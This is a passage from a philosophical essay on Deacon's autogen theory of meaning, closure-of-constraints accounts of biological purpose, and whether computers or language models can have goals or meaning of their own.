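In *How Molecules Became Signs* (2021), Deacon asks what sort of process could treat a molecule as a sign, and answers with three versions of the autogen. The simplest is the one described earlier, whose shell closes again after damage. Deacon counts even this as a minimal interpretation, because the repair restores the difference between the autogen and everything else. But this autogen responds the same way to every kind of damage, and it opens wherever something breaks it, even where there isn't enough substrate for a repair.

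In the second version, substrate molecules can stick to sites on the shell, which weakens as more of them attach. The autogen is therefore more likely to break open in surroundings where it can rebuild itself and perhaps reproduce.

Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose the shell has 30 sites and opens when 15 are occupied at once, and that with *s* substrate molecules nearby, each site is occupied for a fraction *s*/(*s* + 500) of the time. With 100 molecules nearby, about 5 sites are occupied and the shell holds, while with 1,000, about 20 are occupied and it opens. In the earlier calculation, an autogen with 1,000 substrate molecules around it repaired itself and one with 100 did not.

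Autogens could differ in how easily they open. One that opened with only three sites occupied would often scatter its catalysts where it could not recover. One that needed 29 would hardly ever open, and so hardly ever reproduce. Over many generations, selection would favour shells that open at about the right concentration.

Deacon describes this in terms from C. S. Peirce, who founded the modern theory of signs. The sign is the change in the shell's strength. Its object is the suitability of the surroundings for rebuilding, and the work of rebuilding is its *interpretant*, Peirce's word for the effect through which something interprets a sign. Deacon thinks the substrate on the shell is about the surroundings only because the autogen can rebuild itself. If the same molecules weakened a soap bubble, which can't rebuild itself, they would carry no information for the bubble.

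The model also seems to allow for mistakes. If a useless molecule with the same shape as the substrate sticks to the sites, the shell opens, but the catalysts have nothing to work on and the autogen is lost. This is much like the frog snapping at a pellet. Deacon can say that the autogen has misread its surroundings because opening there was bad for it. Selection may have tuned the shell, but on his account the standard for a mistake comes from what the autogen needs, so it would apply even to an autogen that had formed by chance.

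The model gives the simple autogen a response to one thing (molecules on the shell) that is useful because of another (the supply nearby). This is a real but small step towards reference. The autogen can't respond to a supply that isn't touching it, let alone one that will arrive next week.

### From a store of energy to a record

In the third version, a long molecule comes to hold some of the information that keeps the autogen going. Deacon needs this step because adding more kinds of molecule to an autogen adds more possible reactions, and most of these would be useless and would waste energy and materials. An autogen with *n* kinds of molecule has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might react, so four kinds make 6 pairs and twenty make 190.

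His solution starts from a suggestion by the physicist Freeman Dyson. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells, is also one of the building blocks of RNA. Dyson proposed that such molecules, called nucleotides, had carried energy before they carried information. Deacon imagines an autogen that produces nucleotides as a by-product:

1. The nucleotides supply energy for catalysis while the shell is open, which speeds up repair.
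2. Energy-rich molecules could damage a sealed autogen. Linking the nucleotides into a chain, or *polymer*, makes them unreactive until the autogen needs them again.
3. The nucleotides join in random order, but the order affects the chain's shape, so different catalysts stick to different stretches.
4. Catalysts that sit close together on the chain react with each other more often than those that sit far apart. By chance, some chains bring useful partners together and keep wasteful ones apart.
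5. Autogens with those chains repair and reproduce themselves more successfully, so selection preserves the order of their nucleotides.

The catalysts no longer need a chemical preference for the right partners, because the chain puts them together. They can change, and may become better catalysts, without disrupting the system. The constraint now depends on the sequence of one molecule rather than the chemistry of many. Since the chain takes no part in the reactions, it can serve as a stable record of how the rest of the system should behave.

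If this is right, nucleic acids have information about other molecules because a self-maintaining system was already using them. According to Francis Crick's "central dogma" of 1958, information in cells flows from DNA to RNA to protein. Deacon doesn't dispute this for modern cells, but he suggests that researchers studying the origin of the genetic code should start with proteins and ask how their behaviour came to be reflected in nucleic acids.

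Deacon calls this part of his scenario more speculative and says it relies on chemistry nobody has yet described. The last step seems the weakest, because unless something copies a chain's chance arrangement, later generations would lose whatever order selection had favoured. He also says the model falls well short of explaining the genetic code. It does offer a possible way for a molecule that once only stored energy to become a record.

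*Biosemiotics*, a journal about signs in living things, published commentaries on the paper. Joslyn (2021), in *Semiotic and Physical Requirements on Emergent Autogenic System*, thought that Deacon had outlined a plausible way for chemistry to meet two requirements of life, an energy supply and a code. Another commentator argued that the autogen could continue its lineage without a genetic template. That would make the chain less important than Deacon suggests, although Deacon's worry was about complex autogens, and a simple one might not need it.

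A more serious objection was that biology already has the concept of information Deacon wants, in the cybernetic idea of signals that regulate a system. On that view, substrate molecules switch the autogen from closed to open, and describing this control may leave nothing for interpretation to explain. Deacon would presumably reply, as he does about thermostats, that control isn't enough without a stake in the result. That reply again assumes that repair really benefits the autogen.

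### Icon, index and symbol

Deacon's three autogens roughly parallel Peirce's three kinds of sign. An *icon* refers to something by resembling it, as a portrait does. An *index* refers through a real connection, as smoke refers to fire. A *symbol*, such as the word "horse", refers by convention or habit.

Deacon insists that whether an object is an icon, an index or a symbol depends on the interpreter and is not intrinsic to the object. A portrait is an icon of the sitter, but an art historian who recognises the brushwork can use the portrait as an index of the painter. A thermometer is normally an index of temperature, but it is an icon if it reminds someone of a drinking straw.

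Icons are basic for Deacon because they involve the least discrimination. An interpreter treats two things as alike when it doesn't distinguish them, as the simple autogen fails to distinguish one kind of damage from another. Indices depend on icons. Someone who smells smoke and thinks of fire has to recognise the smell as the same one that came with fire before. In the second autogen, the iconic likeness is the fit between substrate and site, and the indexical connection is between the number of occupied sites and the supply of substrate nearby.

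Words, by contrast, are what Deacon calls "ungrounded" in the podcast interview *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, from Hunger for Wholeness, because they neither look like what they stand for nor regularly occur alongside it. People can say "horse" when no horse is present. This lets them discuss things that are absent or have never existed, but it makes it hard to see how a word refers to its object.

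In the abstract of a talk at New York University, Deacon says that this kind of reference depends on icons and indices and grows out of them (Coble, 2023, *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event*). A child may learn "horse" because someone points at one, and pointing is indexical. An adult who says "the horse in that field is lame" relies on "that", and perhaps a gesture, to connect the sentence to a particular field. Nobody could teach "unicorn" by pointing at one, but the word can get its meaning through other words that can be taught that way. Harnad's example of learning "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes" is similar.

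A language model trained only on text receives the words without the pointing or the field. Adding a camera would not change Deacon's verdict. It would correlate the model's states with horses, but for Deacon a correlation isn't an index until some system uses it on its own behalf. The mine gauge, for example, already correlates with gas but doesn't use that correlation on its own behalf. The lack of a camera therefore can't be the main reason for his verdict, and he needs the further claim that a computer has nothing at stake.

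### Deacon on artificial intelligence

The same talk was about how computing differs from thinking. Deacon described the difference as both physical and a matter of signs, and he proposed replacing Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" with "I feel therefore I'm real."

In the Hunger for Wholeness interview, Deacon says that "artificial intelligence" is a terrible name for a simulation of intelligence. He compares it to a simulated solar system, which has no gravity or mass. Similarly, he says, there is no mind or value in AI, and no truth or falsity except what people impose on it.

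The last claim needs care. If a chatbot says that Paris is in Spain, the sentence is false in English, however a reader interprets it. Deacon can accept this, since English is a human convention and people impose the standard in that sense. But then his claim is about borrowed meaning, and it is compatible with a system giving true answers far more reliably than the people who ask it questions.

The second part of the interview, *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon* (Hunger for Wholeness, September 2025), is more favourable to the technology. Deacon is planning a book subtitled "Why Computers Don't Think and Brains Don't Compute", and he says people must understand the difference to combine the two well. He compares AI to the pool in which Narcissus fell in love with his own reflection, but adds that mirrors are useful so long as nobody mistakes the reflection for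 a person. He also compares language models to writing. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories, and Deacon thinks he was right, but writing also lets people today know what Socrates thought.

According to the host's summary of The Trajectory's podcast episode *AI Is a “Deep Fake of Intelligence”* (8 May 2026), Deacon calls current language models a deep fake because they simulate language convincingly without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true.

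Knowing, wanting and caring need different arguments. It is hard to see how anything could care about the truth if nothing could be good or bad for it, so the autogen is relevant to caring and perhaps to wanting. But on a causal theory, a system might know that Paris is in France because its states have the right connections to Paris, whether or not it cares. Deacon can reply that nothing has content, and so nothing can be known, without a self for whom the content matters. That is the central claim of his theory, though, so calling the models fakes gives no additional reason to believe it.

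N. Katherine Hayles, a literary theorist who debated Deacon at the New York event, is more willing than he is to look for meaning in machine-written texts. In the abstract that Coble reproduces, she says that readers should take the texts' machine origins into account, and she proposes ways of interpreting them accordingly. In her later essay *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she asks whether ChatGPT's responses are merely next-word predictions without meaning. Deacon would deny that careful reading could settle this, because a reader can also find meaning in a gauge.

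### Language models as DNA

Deacon makes his most developed proposal about language models with Pourdavood and Jacob in *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon, 2025). They compare a model's role in human culture to DNA's role in a cell. They reject the idea that models are autonomous intelligences, but also think it misleading to call them mere mimicry. They say a model holds "fossils" of meaningful activity, because it keeps the relations among people's words but not the lives in which people used them.

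The comparison rests on four features. *Compression* packs many useful patterns into a small record, as a genome does for the workings of a cell and training does for an enormous quantity of writing. *Decompression* unpacks the record, as when a cell builds proteins or a model produces text. *Externalisation* means that the record is separate from the activity it came from. DNA doesn't take part in the reactions it helps to organise, and a model's weights are not part of anyone's conversation until someone runs the model. *Recursion* means that the results feed back. Some proteins switch genes on and off, and people edit and publish what a model writes, so that it becomes part of the culture.

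Pourdavood and colleagues hold that the stored patterns become meaningful only when people reinterpret them. In their view, language models are valuable because they let people reflect on themselves and try out new ideas when little is at stake.

Much of this can be true whatever one thinks about autogens. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis that works by formulas. Because formulas are traditional, he calls it mechanised tradition, which fits the idea of a compressed cultural record. But Shalizi also says that human culture is pretty formulaic, so the use of formulas can't distinguish a model's sentences from a person's. The claim that only people supply the meaning has to come from Deacon's wider theory.

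DNA does nothing useful without a cell. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) emphasises that organisms need dedicated machinery to translate DNA into proteins, and that the code and this machinery had to evolve together. For a language model, the obvious counterpart to the cell is the person who reads its output. The analogy works well when someone asks for a poem and then reads it.

It works less well for an agent. Suppose one evening a company asks an agent to find out why its payroll program underpays some staff. For ten hours the agent reads files, changes the code, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. At three in the morning it sends out corrected payments, and nobody reads anything it has written until breakfast.

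The software that runs the model is one candidate for the missing cell, since it turns the weights into text and the text into actions, much as a cell's machinery translates DNA. But the cell's machinery is built from instructions in the DNA it reads, and it helps keep the cell alive. The agent's software has no such relation to the weights. The test program is no better a candidate. It reports a failure when the code doesn't do what the test requires, but like a burglar alarm, it has nothing at stake in the result.

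The agent's notes can have effects before anyone reads them. If the agent writes at midnight that the overtime rate is wrong, and changes the code because of this note, the note has helped to determine what people are paid. One could still say that the interpreter is whoever reads the results at breakfast, since a letter keeps its meaning while it waits in a letterbox, but that reading happens too late to explain the note's effect on pay. In a cell, by contrast, the same process interprets DNA and gives it its effects.

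The analogy therefore fails if the cell stands for a human reader. Deacon could repair it by having the cell stand for the company instead. The company wants its staff paid correctly, pays for the electricity, replaces broken machines and is harmed if the payroll is wrong. The agent's midnight note would then be right or wrong by the company's standards even while everyone was asleep, just as a thermostat can fail to keep a house warm while its owners are away. On this version, an agent can work indefinitely without a reader and still have only derived meaning.

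This repair preserves Deacon's verdict, but it requires giving up the claim that the patterns become meaningful only through human reinterpretation. People instead provide a purpose, and they can do so in advance. Pourdavood and colleagues also refer to "maintaining" human interpretation, as does the summary of a talk by Pourdavood in CLEA's *LLMs as Humanity's DNA* (2025). This sounds partly like advice about how people should use the models, and such advice would be unnecessary if human interpretation were guaranteed.

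The repaired analogy also doesn't refute the computational account. A causal theorist can agree that the company chose the goal and still hold that the midnight note was about the overtime rate because of how the agent's states were connected to the payroll files. The agent would then be like the sheepdog bred for human purposes. Deacon answers that the dog, unlike the agent, has its own life to maintain.

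## Accounts based on the closure of constraints

Deacon's reply assumes that a dog has a life of its own to maintain and a payroll agent doesn't. Several philosophers and theoretical biologists have tried to specify what having such a life involves. Like Deacon, they derive standards of success from a system's present organisation rather than its ancestry. But they start from parts that keep one another in existence, instead of starting from flows of energy as he does.

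### From Kant to Kauffman

Immanuel Kant contrasted organisms with watches in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). The parts of a watch move one another, but a watchmaker made them, whereas a tree grows its own leaves, which in turn keep it alive. Kant called organisms natural purposes, but he had great difficulty fitting them into a science whose laws make no reference to purposes. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* points out that closure theorists often cite his phrase "organised and self-organising being".

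In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for what cells do. A cell's reactions make the molecules that carry out those reactions and the membrane that holds them together. Maturana held that living is itself a process of cognition, even in organisms without a nervous system. But he and Varela denied that autopoietic systems have goals. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026), Maturana and Varela's first computer model fell short of full self-production because it needed essential catalysts from outside the system.

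The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen asked what makes the makers. If an enzyme *f* turns *A* into *B*, which he wrote as *f*: *A* → *B*, then *A* is the material cause of *B* and *f* is its efficient cause. Something must also make *f*, something else must make that, and so on without end. Rosen thought that organisms escape this regress because the chain of makers loops back on itself. He defined an organism as a material system "closed to efficient causation", meaning that it makes all its own efficient causes, though it takes in materials from outside. (He also claimed that no computer could fully reproduce this organisation, which is a separate matter.)

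Stuart Kauffman brought energy into the account with his *work–constraint cycle*. In a cell, for example, constraints such as enzymes and membranes direct the energy from sugar into chemical work, and part of that work builds more enzymes and membranes.

### What counts as a constraint

Rosen's account doesn't tell a biologist which parts of a real organism are the efficient causes. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, answer that they are the constraints, and give a definition. Let *A* → *B* be a process in which *A* becomes *B*. Then *C* is a constraint on the process at time scale τ if and only if:

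1. at τ, the process under the influence of *C* differs from the process without it, as far as *B* is concerned
2. at τ, the aspects of *C* that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They bring oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would spread through the body by diffusion. They also keep their shape while the blood circulates. Over a longer period, however, the body grows new vessels and their layout changes. Something is therefore a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale.

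An enzyme is also a constraint. It changes briefly when it binds to a molecule, but returns to its original form once the reaction is over. The reaction could in principle happen without the enzyme, though it might take centuries.

Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart fits the rule that constraints supply no energy, even though it pushes the blood. They say the push comes from the muscle cells' stored chemical energy, which each beat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns that energy into movement and is much the same after the beat as before.

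### Constraints that maintain one another

Most constraints wear out eventually, so something has to repair or replace them. On Montévil and Mossio's definition, *C*₁ depends on *C*₂ when *C*₁ is a constraint at one time scale, τ₁, and *C*₂ is a constraint at another, τ₂, on a process that produces the aspects of *C*₁ that matter for its role:

*A*₁ → *B*₁ under *C*₁, at τ₁

*A*₂ → *C*₁ under *C*₂, at τ₂

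Suppose an enzyme splits a sugar molecule in a hundredth of a second, and the cell takes a minute to build the enzyme (both figures are invented). The enzyme is a constraint on the sugar over the hundredth of a second, but over the minute it is the product of another process, in which structures called ribosomes assemble amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. The ribosomes and the RNA survive this process unchanged, so they are constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on them.

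The dependence is *direct* if no later step completes the result. The RNA directly affects how many copies of the enzyme the cell makes, but it affects their final shape only indirectly, because other proteins act on them last.

A set of constraints is closed if every member *C*ᵢ meets two conditions:

1. *C*ᵢ depends directly on at least one other member of the set.
2. At least one other member of the set depends on *C*ᵢ.

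Montévil and Mossio add that a strictly closed set of constraints cannot be split into two closed sets. Without this condition, two separate cats would count as one system.

They illustrate this with five constraints. *C*₂, *C*₃ and *C*₄ form the closed system because each produces and depends on constraints within that group. *C*₅ belongs to the surroundings because none of the five produces it, although it helps to produce another constraint. *C*₁ also belongs to the surroundings, since it depends on another constraint but produces none.

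A ball rolling down an inclined plane does not show closure of constraints. The plane is a constraint because it changes the ball's path and the rolling leaves it unchanged, but the rolling does nothing to make or maintain the plane. The water cycle lacks closure for a different reason. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds, but each stage turns into the next, so none stays unchanged while directing how another forms. The main constraints, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside the cycle.

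Closure also can't exist at a single moment. Suppose that *C*₂ depends on *C*₃, *C*₃ on *C*₄, and *C*₄ on *C*₂. Each acts at its own time scale, and the process that makes it runs at the time scale of the constraint it depends on. The differences between these scales have to cancel out:

(τ₂ − τ₃) + (τ₃ − τ₄) + (τ₄ − τ₂) = 0

Unless all three scales are equal, at least one constraint acts faster than the process that makes it, and at least one acts more slowly. The sugar-splitting enzyme acts faster than it is made. The body makes another enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, much faster than that enzyme can harden bone. To find out whether a system is closed, one has to follow it long enough to include its slowest repairs.

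### Goals and norms

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) use closure to argue, against Maturana and Varela, that organisms have goals. An animal's heart pumps its blood, the blood keeps the rest of the body alive, and the body maintains the heart. The heart therefore still exists partly because of what it does. This does not require an effect to come before its cause, because the heart's beating at one time helps to maintain it later.

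Mossio and Bich conclude that an organism's goal is to maintain its own conditions of existence. A knife's purpose, by contrast, is to cut, and that purpose belongs to the people who make and use knives. The function of each constraint in a closed set is its contribution to maintaining the set, and the constraint performs well or badly according to whether it makes that contribution.

The closure account gives Swampman's heart a function from his first minute, unlike a theory based on ancestry. But it has more trouble with damaged organs. A pineal gland that secretes no melatonin contributes nothing to the body now, so it is hard to see how it could have a function it fails to perform. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, describes a reply by Mossio and the philosopher Alvaro Moreno that some parts of the body regulate others, and a part can fail by the standard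 its regulators set. If the brain still signals to the gland at night and the gland doesn't respond, the gland is malfunctioning by the body's present standards. This reply works only while the regulators survive, whereas on a theory based on ancestry an organ keeps its function however bad the damage.

The sceptic's doubt about the autogen also applies here. If the heart stops, the animal dies, but physics does not imply that hearts ought to beat. Mossio and Bich can answer that the norm is conditional, meaning that the heart has to beat if the system is to go on existing. Many things have conditions for going on existing, as a sandcastle needs dry weather, but an organism differs in that its own activity helps to meet them. That makes survival an objective reference point for judging the activity, but does not settle whether survival is a good for the organism.

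### Precariousness and sense-making

The philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo try to answer that question by looking at how organisms deal with their surroundings. They belong to the enactive tradition, which grew out of Varela's work. Thompson uses Varela's example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. A sugar molecule has the same structure whether or not bacteria exist, but it is food only for an organism whose metabolism needs it. The organism's needs give things in its surroundings a significance they would otherwise lack, which Varela and Thompson call *sense-making*.

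In 2005 Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone can't explain how an organism can be doing better or worse. Two bacteria might have equal stores of energy, with one store filling up and the other draining so fast that it will be empty in an hour. Both bacteria are producing themselves now, and on the original definition of autopoiesis a system either produces itself or doesn't, so the definition gives no sense in which the second is doing worse. Di Paolo thought that an organism must also be *adaptive*, meaning that it detects when it is nearing the limits of its viability and changes what it does. If the second bacterium turns towards more sugar because its store is falling, the difference between filling and draining matters to how it behaves, and not only to a biologist who compares the two.

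The organism must also be *precarious*, meaning that its component processes would run down without each other's support, so it can't just pause. On this view, nothing is good or bad for a stone, because a stone needs nothing. A precarious system that regulates its exchanges with the world has a perspective, in the sense that events help or threaten it and it responds accordingly. Having a perspective in this sense doesn't imply consciousness.

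*Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) later revised the closure account in a similar direction. Bich concedes that closure applies to too many systems and explains too little of what organisms do. A cell makes some of its proteins only some of the time, and it makes the energy carrier ATP from glucose only when ATP is low. It therefore needs what Bich calls regulatory control, in which second-order constraints respond to conditions by adjusting other constraints. For example, some enzymes called kinases switch metabolic enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present.

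The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A thermostat serves its owner's purpose but has none of its own. Bich adds that a regulated organism also actively pursues its purpose, since it selects among several ways of staying alive. This seems to improve on Jonas's distinction, because there is little reason to say that a system responds to things as good or bad if it can do only one thing.

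López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept that embodied self-maintenance matters, but complain that enactive theorists do not always specify which internal organisation makes anticipation possible. It is harder still to explain how a system for which things can be good or bad comes to have states that can be true or false. Mark Bickhard's theory of content attempts this, whereas sense-making by itself explains only why, for example, sugar matters to a bacterium.

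### Why Deacon starts from thermodynamics

Deacon agrees with these theorists on much, including Kauffman's cycle. Mossio and Bich share his view that natural selection presupposes self-maintaining organisms. But he disagrees about what an adequate definition must include. Montévil and Mossio pick out what a flow of energy leaves unchanged. Deacon thinks the direction of the flow matters too, because self-organising processes tend to use up the conditions they need.

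The autogen's two catalysts show why this might matter. Suppose A and B are in open water without a shell. A speeds up the production of B while remaining unchanged, and B does the same for A. Each depends directly on the other, so they seem to meet the literal definition of a closed set. But in the earlier calculation, they used up nearly all their substrate and then disappeared, because no shell stopped the reaction.

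Deacon therefore defines the autogen by how each process limits the other's tendency to exhaust itself. He also offers an account of how mutual dependence could begin. A closure theorist can answer that no organisation lasts for ever, and that mutual dependence may be real even if it is brief.

Bich's revision brings the two sides closer, because nothing regulates two unshelled catalysts. But it also raises a doubt about the simplest autogen, whose shell stops catalysis but doesn't control when it restarts. The second autogen comes closer to regulation in Bich's sense because it responds to the substrate around it. The long inactive periods needn't count against either autogen, since a closed organisation may unfold over any length of time.

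### The liberality objection

The philosopher Justin Garson argues that theories of this kind are too liberal because they assign functions to things that plainly have none. Rider reports two of his cases. In one, gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out every scientist who comes to seal the leak. The leak thereby keeps itself going, but that is not its function. In the other, each panic attack makes a person with panic disorder more nervous, and so makes the next attack more likely, but the disorder is clearly a dysfunction.

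Garson argues against roughly the view that a trait has a function if performing it helps the trait persist. Closure requires more than that. The crack in the pipe constrains the escaping gas, but the gas doesn't produce the crack. It only keeps away the people who would mend it. Mossio and Moreno similarly describe balls bouncing forever on a frictionless billiard table. The motion continues by itself, but it doesn't make or repair the balls.

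Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest identified set of mutually dependent constraints, so the living body counts as closed, but the panic disorder within it does not. If the senses and nervous system signal danger when there isn't any, they are failing in their regulatory role.

Simple physical systems are harder for these accounts to handle. According to Bich, some theorists hold that the pattern of a convection cell constrains the molecules that make it up, and so helps to maintain itself. He thinks the pattern is better seen as an effect of the molecules' motion, and points out that it depends entirely on external conditions. But he admits that his 2014 paper with Mossio gave no principled way to exclude such systems. Ecosystems are also a problem, because some may achieve closure. On these accounts they would then have goals, although few people would say that a forest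 pursues anything.

Rider thinks that this exchange of cases and conditions could go on indefinitely, and that it rests on a misunderstanding. He thinks closure works best as a theoretical model, not as a definition of life or function. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't maximize generality, realism and precision all at once, and closure theorists have chosen generality. The French engineer Sadi Carnot likewise described an ideal engine that he had no plans to build, and people learned a great deal about real engines from it.

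Rider gives evidence that this model helps researchers. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used it to study breast cells growing in a three-dimensional culture. They listed the constraints on the cells, including mechanical forces and the supply of nutrients, so that experimenters could vary them and see how the tissue changed. Researchers can also use the model to identify what a simulation leaves out. For example, Moreno and the biophysicist Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo objected that simulated metabolisms run with arbitrary times and energies, whereas a real one has to store energy for later and coordinate reactions that take different times.

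This is a good defence of closure as a tool for biologists, but it makes closure less useful for explaining intentionality. A model may be useful even if the system it describes has no goals of its own. If cells have goals and thermostats don't, that difference must exist regardless of how biologists choose to model them. Rider acknowledges that closure theorists mean to describe the real causal structure of organisms. But if their claim about goals rests on that description, they can't dismiss Garson's cases merely because all models simplify.

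### A running computer

A computer's dependence on the power grid does not by itself rule out closure, because systems with closure also take in energy from outside, as plants take in sunlight. Closure depends on whether the system produces the structures that direct that energy.

| Constraint | What it directs | What makes or renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors and wiring | Currents in the chip | A chip factory |
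| Grid and power supply | Electricity at a steady voltage | The power company and manufacturers |
| Heat sensor and speed control | How fast the chip runs | The factory |
| Programs on disk | What the machine loads into memory | Programmers or other programs |
| Bits in working memory | Which transistors switch next | The running machine |

The last row shows that a computer renews some of its constraints. In the usual kind of working memory, each bit is an electric charge that leaks away, and a circuit rewrites it about fifteen times a second. The bit stays fixed for the billionths of a second in which it directs a current, but over a longer period it depends on the rewriting circuit. The bits don't repair that circuit, however. The heat sensor resembles regulation in Bich's sense because it slows the chip before it overheats. This may delay damage, but nothing in the machine replaces a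 worn-out transistor. At the level of hardware, then, the makers supply the constraints and the set is not closed.

Software is a less clear case. Engineers sometimes run two programs, P and Q, that monitor each other. If Q crashes, P loads a fresh copy of it from disk, and Q does the same for P. While P is running, its pattern of charges directs currents and stays the same, so it is a constraint. P's pattern also directs the process that restores Q's pattern, and vice versa. Under a literal reading of the definition, P and Q seem to form a closed set. They rely on transistors they didn't make, but organisms also rely on external constraints.

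Closure theorists could accept this result and say that P and Q have the modest goal of continuing to run. Or they might prefer to exclude both for the reason Rubin and colleagues give about John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, which is that these patterns copy themselves by rules imposed from outside. What P's pattern does also depends on how someone designed the processor. A cell follows rules it didn't make too, but those are laws of chemistry, and Montévil and Mossio distinguish laws of nature, which need no cause, from constraints, which do. The processor is a constraint that someone made and that will wear out, and neither P nor Q can rebuild it.

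This seems the best reply, but it makes closure a matter of degree, as Montévil and Mossio allow when they speak of a "tendency to closure". A cell rebuilds most of the structures that direct its energy, while P and Q restore only patterns of charge. The reply leaves open how much a system must rebuild before it has goals of its own. Deacon would presumably exclude P and Q more directly, because restoring a program does nothing to secure the flow of energy or keep it from running out.

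A language model's weights are more like the inclined plane. They are constraints on the production of text because they stay fixed while the model answers, but answering a question doesn't help maintain them. If the memory that holds them fails, engineers or their software load another copy. An agent that could run code to restore its own weights would be much like P and Q.

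## Does purposive organisation cause anything of its own?

On Deacon's account and the closure account, organisms have purposes because of how their processes depend on one another. But each process consists of molecules colliding, binding and breaking apart. If the molecules do all the causing, "purpose" may be only a convenient way to describe complicated chemistry. Organisms would then differ from computers mainly in how people find it useful to describe them, and it is hard to see why that difference should decide which of them can have beliefs.

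### Weak and strong emergence

An *emergent* property belongs to a whole but not to any of its parts. A traffic jam, for example, can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The jam is only *weakly* emergent, because its movement follows from the positions of the cars and the way drivers react to one another, even if working this out takes a simulation. A *strongly* emergent whole would have causal powers that didn't follow from its parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them. Someone who knew the position of every molecule in it and all of molecular physics would still predict its behaviour wrongly. In the 1920s the philosopher C. D. Broad thought that chemical compounds might be like this, but quantum mechanics soon explained how atoms bond.

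The autogen looks weakly emergent. In the earlier calculation, its repair followed from the number of molecules and the speed of their reactions, and the equations had no term for purpose.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Bich and Mossio (2011), in *On the Role of Constraints in the Emergence of Biological Organization*, count an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim among the main challenges to any theory of emergence. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, illustrate the problem with Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. Four claims about Sid seem plausible:

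1. Sid's wish to climb the hill makes his legs move.
2. The wish depends on a state of his brain but is not the same thing as any physical state.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. Physical events don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes.

These claims can't all be true. By the third, something physical, presumably a process in Sid's brain, is enough to move his legs. By the second, that process isn't his wish. The fourth rules out the wish as an additional cause, which contradicts the first. Two assassins may shoot the same man at the same moment, but it would be astonishing if every human action had two causes in this way. The third claim is known as the causal closure of the physical, and is unrelated to the closure of constraints.

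Rejecting the first claim means accepting *epiphenomenalism*, the view that wishes accompany what the brain does but have no effects. Kim preferred to reject the second claim for beliefs and desires, which he thought were physical states that people identify by their causal role. Believers in strong emergence reject the third. The same choices arise if we replace Sid's wish with the autogen's purpose, and the movement of his legs with the closing of its shell.

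Bulle (2025), in *The Causal Closure of the Physical Challenged in the Light of Causality*, disputes the third claim, arguing that evolution involves essential chance and that the effects a mutation may have on an organism's functions do not follow necessarily from what existed before. But Kim's argument needs only a small change to allow for chance. If physical conditions fix the probability of each event, a purpose can't alter what happens.

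### Fodor's army

Fodor raised a similar objection to Deacon in his London Review of Books review. An army may overrun a country although no single soldier could, but Fodor asked in what sense the army does anything beyond what the soldiers do. In his view the army just is the soldiers "taken together", and it would be a sort of miracle if its powers didn't reduce to theirs. He suspected that Deacon often mistook the statistical properties of large groups for emergent ones. He also thought emergence leads, perhaps inevitably, to epiphenomenalism. If neural states are the real causes of behaviour, beliefs that merely emerge from them seem to have no effect on it.

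These complaints apply to different views. If the army is the soldiers taken together, the army did overrun the country. Likewise, an autogen's purpose could cause its repair if the purpose just is the way its molecules are organised. Epiphenomenalism is a problem only for someone who thinks the purpose is something beyond that organisation.

Kim's argument is as much a problem for the beliefs of Fodor's robot as for the purposes of Deacon's autogen. Fodor argued in 1974 that psychology doesn't reduce to physics, because very different physical systems can share the same mental state. That commits him to something like the second claim about Sid.

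### Constraints and configurations

García-Valdecasas and Deacon don't discuss Kim, but they claim that purpose has physical effects. They say that constraints are "only relational", so the constraint in an autogen is not an extra part that pushes the molecules.

Suppose a chemist breaks open a thousand autogens and stirs their contents into a large tank. Every molecule is still there, but the catalysts are now too far apart to catalyse one another's formation, and no shells form. The tank differs from the intact autogens only in how the molecules are arranged, so the arrangement accounts for the different outcome.

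A list of the molecules is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. This is consistent with Kim's third claim, because the distances between molecules are also physical facts and can be part of a sufficient physical cause. Deacon's reply doesn't refute that claim and is strongest as a denial of the second. On this reading, the autogen's purpose is a physical organisation and causes whatever that organisation causes.

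Many different molecules could have the same organisation, so it can't be identical to any particular arrangement of them. The philosopher Stephen Yablo suggested a way to deal with such cases. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. The scarlet colour is enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson card too, so it is more accurate to say that it pecked because the card was red. Red and scarlet don't compete as causes, since scarlet is one way of being red. Similarly, the autogen could have repaired itself with other catalysts, so long as they were linked in the same way. The fourth claim is then true of separate causes, such as the two assassins, but not of an organisation and the molecules that have it. Organisation can therefore be one of the causes of repair without adding a new force.

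In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) make the bolder claim that parts related in the right way form a configuration with properties that don't reduce to those of the parts, and so with distinctive causal powers. In a closed set of constraints, the constraints also maintain one another. Mossio and colleagues don't think their account requires the stronger assumption that the whole acts on its own parts.

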